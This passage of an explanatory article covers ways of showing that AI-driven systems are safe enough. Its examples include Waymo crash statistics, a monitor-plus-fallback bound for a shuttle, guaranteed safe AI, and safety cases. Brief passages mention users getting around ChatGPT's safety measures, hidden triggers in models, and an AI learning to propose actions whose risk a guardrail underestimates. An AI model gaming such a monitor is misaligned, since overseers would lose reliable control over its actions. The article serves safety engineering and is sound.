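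The data are much stronger for more frequent crashes. The table compares Waymo's crash rates with those of human drivers in the same areas, excluding freeways. The number of crashes in the last column is calculated from the published rates and percentages.

| Outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Waymo's crashes, and the number expected of human drivers |
|---|---|---|---|
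| Death or serious injury | 0.01 | 0.21 | About 3, against 58 |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | About 80, against 440 |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | About 180, against 1,020 |

Chance can't plausibly explain a difference between 3 and 58. The figures come from the company, but it uses legally required crash reports and publishes the data so that others can check the results. An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety examined about 50 million driverless miles up to 2024 and found 68 percent fewer police-reportable crashes and 81 percent fewer injury crashes (IIHS, *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*, 2026). The reduction in police-reportable crashes was 76 percent in Phoenix but only 35 percent in San Francisco, and Austin's small sample showed a slight increase.

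Outside researchers can calculate driverless crash rates only for Waymo. Companies must report crashes but not mileage, and IIHS notes that only Waymo volunteers its driverless mileage.

Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) reports that some critics object to comparing Waymo's cars with average human drivers, because the average includes old cars and distracted drivers. They say the comparison may mainly show that automatic emergency braking works. Waymo cites a study of insurance claims, done with the insurer Swiss Re, in which its cars had 90 percent fewer injury claims over 25 million miles, even when compared with recent models. Infobae also reports Koopman's criticism that combined statistics can work as publicity and make unusual failures seem less important.

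Reports of individual crashes show some of what the totals leave out. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* reviewed 78 crashes involving driverless Waymos between August 2025 and March 2026 that caused an injury or set off an airbag. In 48 of them, another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind. When Waymo's cars made mistakes, they were usually being too cautious. In October 2025, a routing error sent a car onto a freeway near the Golden Gate Bridge that it was not qualified to use, and it stopped in the right lane. Two minutes later, an SUV swerving around it hit a pickup truck, which broke through a railing and fell more than 15 feet onto the road below. Two people in the truck complained of back pain. The car's fallback of stopping had created a new hazard on a freeway without a shoulder.

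Waymo's total also combines many versions of its software. Waymo correctly explains that dividing the miles by version would weaken the statistics, but the rule of three applies to a system that doesn't change. If a company drove 200 million miles a year and replaced its software every two months, each version would cover about 33 million miles. Even with no deaths, that would only show that the version's fatality rate was below 9 per 100 million miles, which is eight times the national average. Treating the versions as one system assumes that new versions are at least as safe as old ones, and the software update behind Waymo's school bus violations is a counterexample.

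Showing that a system meets aviation's limit for catastrophic failures would take even more evidence. At 25 mph, 271.3 million miles take about 11 million hours. Even with no deaths, the rule of three would give an upper bound of about 3 deaths in 11 million hours, nearly 300 times aviation's limit. Human drivers don't meet that limit either, since the American average at the same speed is one death in 3.7 million hours.

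### A monitor that may be perfect

Testing can establish moderate failure rates, such as one in 10,000. *Reasoning about the Reliability of Diverse Two-Channel Systems in Which One Channel Is "Possibly Perfect"* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) shows how adding a simple monitor can make such a rate much lower. The system has a complex channel and a second channel so simple that it may be perfect, meaning that it will never fail however long it runs. On the shuttle, the complex channel is the driving model, and the simple one is an output monitor with a braking fallback. A demand is a situation in which the shuttle has to slow down to avoid killing someone.

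Let *p* be the probability that the driving model fails on a demand, and *q* the probability that the monitor is imperfect. Then

probability that both fail on a demand ≤ *p* × *q*

The proof has three steps.

1. A perfect monitor never fails, so both can fail on the same demand only if the driving model fails and the monitor is imperfect.
2. Whether the monitor is imperfect was settled when engineers built it. It doesn't change from one demand to the next, so it has no influence on which demands the driving model gets wrong.
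3. The two events are therefore independent, and the designers may multiply their probabilities.

If the driving model fails on 1 in 10,000 demands and the monitor has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being imperfect, the probability that both fail is at most 1 in 10 million per demand. The designers need about 30,000 failure-free demands to support the driving model's figure by testing, but they would need 30 million to show 1 in 10 million by testing the complete shuttle.

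Multiplying is not justified if 1 in 1,000 is only the monitor's overall failure rate. A common-mode failure could then cause the monitor to miss all of the driving model's failures, and the bound would remain 1 in 10,000.

There is a 99.9 percent chance that the monitor is perfect and the two never fail together, and a 0.1 percent chance that it is imperfect, in which case they might fail together on up to 1 in 10,000 demands. For a shuttle with 100 demands a day, the second case could mean up to one fatal failure every 100 days. The result therefore does not mean that a fatal failure would happen once every 10 million demands.

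The bound depends on several assumptions:

- The monitor enforces the right requirement. A program that perfectly enforces a speed cap doesn't protect anyone from a live cable.
- The sensors, computer and brakes work. Engineers have to calculate hardware failures separately.
- The assessors can justify the figure of 1 in 1,000. It is a degree of belief that they form from proofs, reviews and tests, and no experiment measures it directly.
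- Their doubts about the two channels are separate. One misunderstanding about the streets could make both estimates wrong.

Littlewood and Rushby allow for shared doubts by assigning a probability *C* to both estimates being completely wrong. The bound then becomes *C* + (1 − *C*) × *p* × *q*. If *C* is 1 in 100,000, the bound is also about 1 in 100,000, a hundred times higher than before. Improving the monitor further would hardly change it.

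The bound also covers only misses. Littlewood and Rushby analyse accidents caused by false blocks separately.

The theorem is almost no help with a learned monitor. If the monitor misses 1 percent of pedestrians in tests, it is certainly imperfect, so *q* is 1 and the bound is just the driving model's failure rate. Such a monitor may still save lives, but the rule that brakes for any solid object is more likely to be perfect, at least in its code.

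### Replacing tests with proof

Dalrymple and colleagues want to rely on proof for the AI system as a whole. They argue that testers can find failures but can't establish that none are left. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months before its release, yet users found ways around its safety measures within a day. Testers would also be unlikely to find a trigger that someone had deliberately hidden in a model. Dalrymple and colleagues compare AI systems to bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, but the failure rate fell below 0.4 percent per decade as engineers understood the theory better.

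Their proposal, called guaranteed safe AI, has three components.

| Component | What it does | Example for the shuttle |
|---|---|---|
| World model | Describes mathematically how the system affects its surroundings | The brakes slow the shuttle by at least 4 m/s², and a person may step out of any hidden space |
| Safety specification | Defines which effects are acceptable | The shuttle never touches a person while it is moving |
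| Verifier | Produces evidence, which others can check, that the system meets the specification in the world model | A program proves that the shuttle can always stop within the visible distance |

The strongest guarantee is a proof that the system meets the specification for every input. A weaker one is an upper limit on the probability of a violation, and the weakest is an estimate of that limit that becomes more accurate with more computing power. Each guarantee holds only relative to the world model, which should include every future effect that matters to the specification and overestimate the danger where the designers are unsure.

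In a variant that Bengio describes in *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail*, a program checks each action before it happens. It estimates an upper bound on the probability that the action would violate the specification, and blocks the action if the bound is too high. Since the correct explanation of the data is unknown, the program searches for a cautious one that is still plausible.

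Suppose a dark shape is in the lane and the driving model outputs a plan to drive over it. This example simplifies the method and uses invented figures.

| Hypothesis | Probability given the data | Chance of serious harm if true |
|---|---|---|
| Plastic bag | 90% | 0% |
| Cardboard box | 8% | 1% |
| Crouching child | 2% | 90% |

The average risk is about 1.9 percent. If the program treats every hypothesis with a probability of at least 1 percent as plausible, the bound is 90 percent, and the shuttle has to stop. A cut-off of 5 percent excludes the hypothesis that the object is a child, and the bound drops to 1 percent. A high cut-off can therefore exclude the true hypothesis, but lowering it makes the shuttle stop for many plastic bags. The bound also gives no assurance if the true explanation was never among the hypotheses, so the coverage condition must still hold.

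Bengio and his co-authors proved bounds of this kind and tested them in toy settings small enough for exact calculation. He lists the remaining problems, including how to avoid grossly overestimating risk, how to find the cautious hypothesis quickly enough, and how to correct for errors when a neural network estimates the probabilities. An AI might also learn to propose actions whose risk the estimator underestimates.

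### Where critics and defenders disagree

Some critics of guaranteed safe AI use formal proofs in their own work but object to the claim that proofs could cover an AI system's effects on the physical world. The dispute concerns each of the proposal's three components and the kind of system the proposal is meant for.

The world model attracts the most criticism. Before the Perseverance rover landed on Mars in 2021, engineers used a formal tool to check the design of a computer that helped it land. The check covered every permitted input, but not the descent itself or the possibility that a transistor might break. Living things are even harder to model. In 2022, a leading simulation of one very simple cell covered 20 minutes of its life, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. Critics conclude that nobody can prove that a new DNA sequence is harmless to people.

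Defenders reply that a model can be useful without being exact, as long as it includes everything that could happen. If the shuttle's model assumes only that the brakes achieve at least 2 metres per second squared, instead of 4, the speed cap where a person could appear 6 metres ahead drops from about 19 km/h to 14. But the proof then also holds on many wet roads. For DNA, the defenders would avoid predicting harm by having a synthesis machine accept only sequences on a list that a biosafety board had approved.

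Both examples work because designers can give up some usefulness in exchange for certainty, but it is less clear how far this approach extends. If designers assume that a pedestrian could appear anywhere at any moment, they can prove a shuttle safe only while it is parked. They could instead assume that pedestrians appear only from hidden spaces beside the road, but then the proof doesn't cover someone who falls from a footbridge.

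The specification raises a different problem because, as Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge, neither "harm" nor "cause" is easy to define formally. They suggest defining these terms for particular settings, or using several specifications at once where one might be wrong. For the shuttle, a ban on touching people while moving is a good approximation of avoiding harm, although it ignores passengers who fall when the shuttle brakes. A harmful dose for a patient with sepsis is much harder to define, and critics doubt that anyone could formally specify that an AI must not exploit human psychology.

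The two sides agree more about the verifier. Both accept that proving general properties of a very large neural network is probably impractical. Defenders therefore want the AI to submit a proof with each proposed action, which a small program would check before the action takes effect. Checking a proof is far easier than finding one. This approach removes the need to understand the network, but the proof still applies only to the world model.

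Finally, critics complain that advocates argue for the proposal's importance by pointing to powerful general-purpose AI, but for its feasibility by pointing to narrow, well-understood domains. Defenders answer that they don't consider the proposal a complete solution and that proofs for narrow domains are worth having. The narrow version is the one that applies to the shuttle.

Suppose a proof limits fatal failures to one per billion hours as long as the world model is right, but the real world departs from the model in a dangerous way once every 100,000 hours. The overall bound is then about one fatal failure per 100,000 hours. Showing by observation alone that such departures happen less than once per billion hours would again take 3 billion hours.

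However, assumptions are often easier to test than accident rates. The shuttle's computer can measure its braking strength at every stop. If the weakest of 100,000 stops reached 5 metres per second squared, the designers know they have some margin above the assumed 4. A count of crashes would only show that none had occurred. Defenders also propose checking during operation whether the measurements still fit the model, and switching to a backup if they don't. This check can detect weak brakes, but not a danger that the sensors don't register.

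### What engineers have demonstrated

The clearest results concern small components with precisely defined inputs. In *Reluplex* (2017), Guy Katz, Clark Barrett and colleagues proved properties of neural networks that advise aircraft on how to avoid each other. For most of the 45 networks, they proved that the network never reports a clear path when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. Each network had 300 neurons and took five numbers as input, such as the distance and direction of the other aircraft. The proof didn't cover the instruments that measure these numbers. A network that finds pedestrians in camera images has far more possible inputs, and nobody can write down which of them contain a pedestrian.

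Engineers have also proved rules about motion, including the following-distance rules in *Slow Down, Move Over*. These proofs cover vehicles that brake and react as the model assumes.

There is much less evidence for the complete proposal. In early 2025, even some supporters agreed that there were no compelling demonstrations yet, although Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency was funding projects to develop them. They thought it unfair to accuse a proposal less than a year old of empty promises, and they expected AI that writes proofs to speed up the work. Zheng and colleagues' 2026 plan to use large models for specifications and missing assumptions is still a research agenda. Better automated proofs would help with the verifier but wouldn't show whether the world model left something out.

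### What a safety case may claim

When neither testing nor proof is enough alone, developers combine them in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use in particular surroundings. Waymo prepares one before it releases a new configuration of its system. The main claim is the "absence of unreasonable risk", and the company uses crash statistics after release to check whether the argument was sound. Waymo states that a lower crash rate than human drivers have does not alone show that a system is safe enough.

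Bloomfield and Rushby want assessors to look for defeaters, which are reasons why a claim might be false despite the evidence. An ice patch is a defeater for the shuttle's speed cap. The designers can answer it by excluding freezing weather from the ODD, or accept the remaining doubt if they can show that it is small. They have to record these doubts in the argument so that a regulator can judge them.

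They also explain how airliners can carry software that nobody has tested for billions of hours. If careful development justifies 90 percent confidence that a program contains no fault that could cause a catastrophe, the chance that it never causes one is at least 90 percent, however long the fleet flies. Test flights and early service provide some protection in case the program does contain a fault. This reasoning does not apply to the shuttle's driving model, because nobody can be 90 percent confident that a learned model will never overlook a pedestrian, but it may apply to the monitor.

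A safety case for the shuttle could therefore contain claims like these, again with invented figures.

| Evidence | Claim it supports |
|---|---|
| A proof from the stopping-distance formula | The speed cap prevents collisions with people who step out from behind a van, if the brakes, delay and distances are as assumed |
| Formal verification and review of the monitor's code | With 99.9 percent confidence, the code always enforces the cap |
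| 30,000 failure-free, representative demands | With 95 percent confidence, the driving model fails on fewer than 1 in 10,000 demands |
| A log of 10,000 events, with 30 types seen once | About 0.3 percent of events are of new types (the Good-Turing estimate), and an unknown share of these is dangerous |
| 10,000 hours of service without a death | With 95 percent confidence, there are fewer than 3 fatal failures in 10,000 hours from all causes |

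Together, the first three rows support the claim that the parked van scenario is very unlikely to kill anyone, as long as the assumptions hold. Adding the error probabilities of the two confidence statements gives at most a 5.1 percent chance that either is wrong. But only the last row includes causes that nobody listed, and its bound is 300,000 times aviation's limit for a catastrophic failure. The figure for the van can't be extended to everything that might happen on the street, because the log contains no information about how deadly the unseen events are.

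An operator can strengthen the evidence in the last row by expanding the service in small steps. Littlewood and Strigini's formula gives a fleet with 10,000 failure-free hours a 91 percent chance of completing another 1,000 without a fatal failure, after which the operator can extend the service again. If the operator instead expanded tenfold at once, to another 100,000 hours, the chance would be only 9 percent.

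If the designers replace the driving model, the 10,000-hour record no longer describes the system in service. They also have to repeat the 30,000 demands with the new model. The evidence about the monitor's code remains valid as long as they don't change the code or the conditions it runs under.
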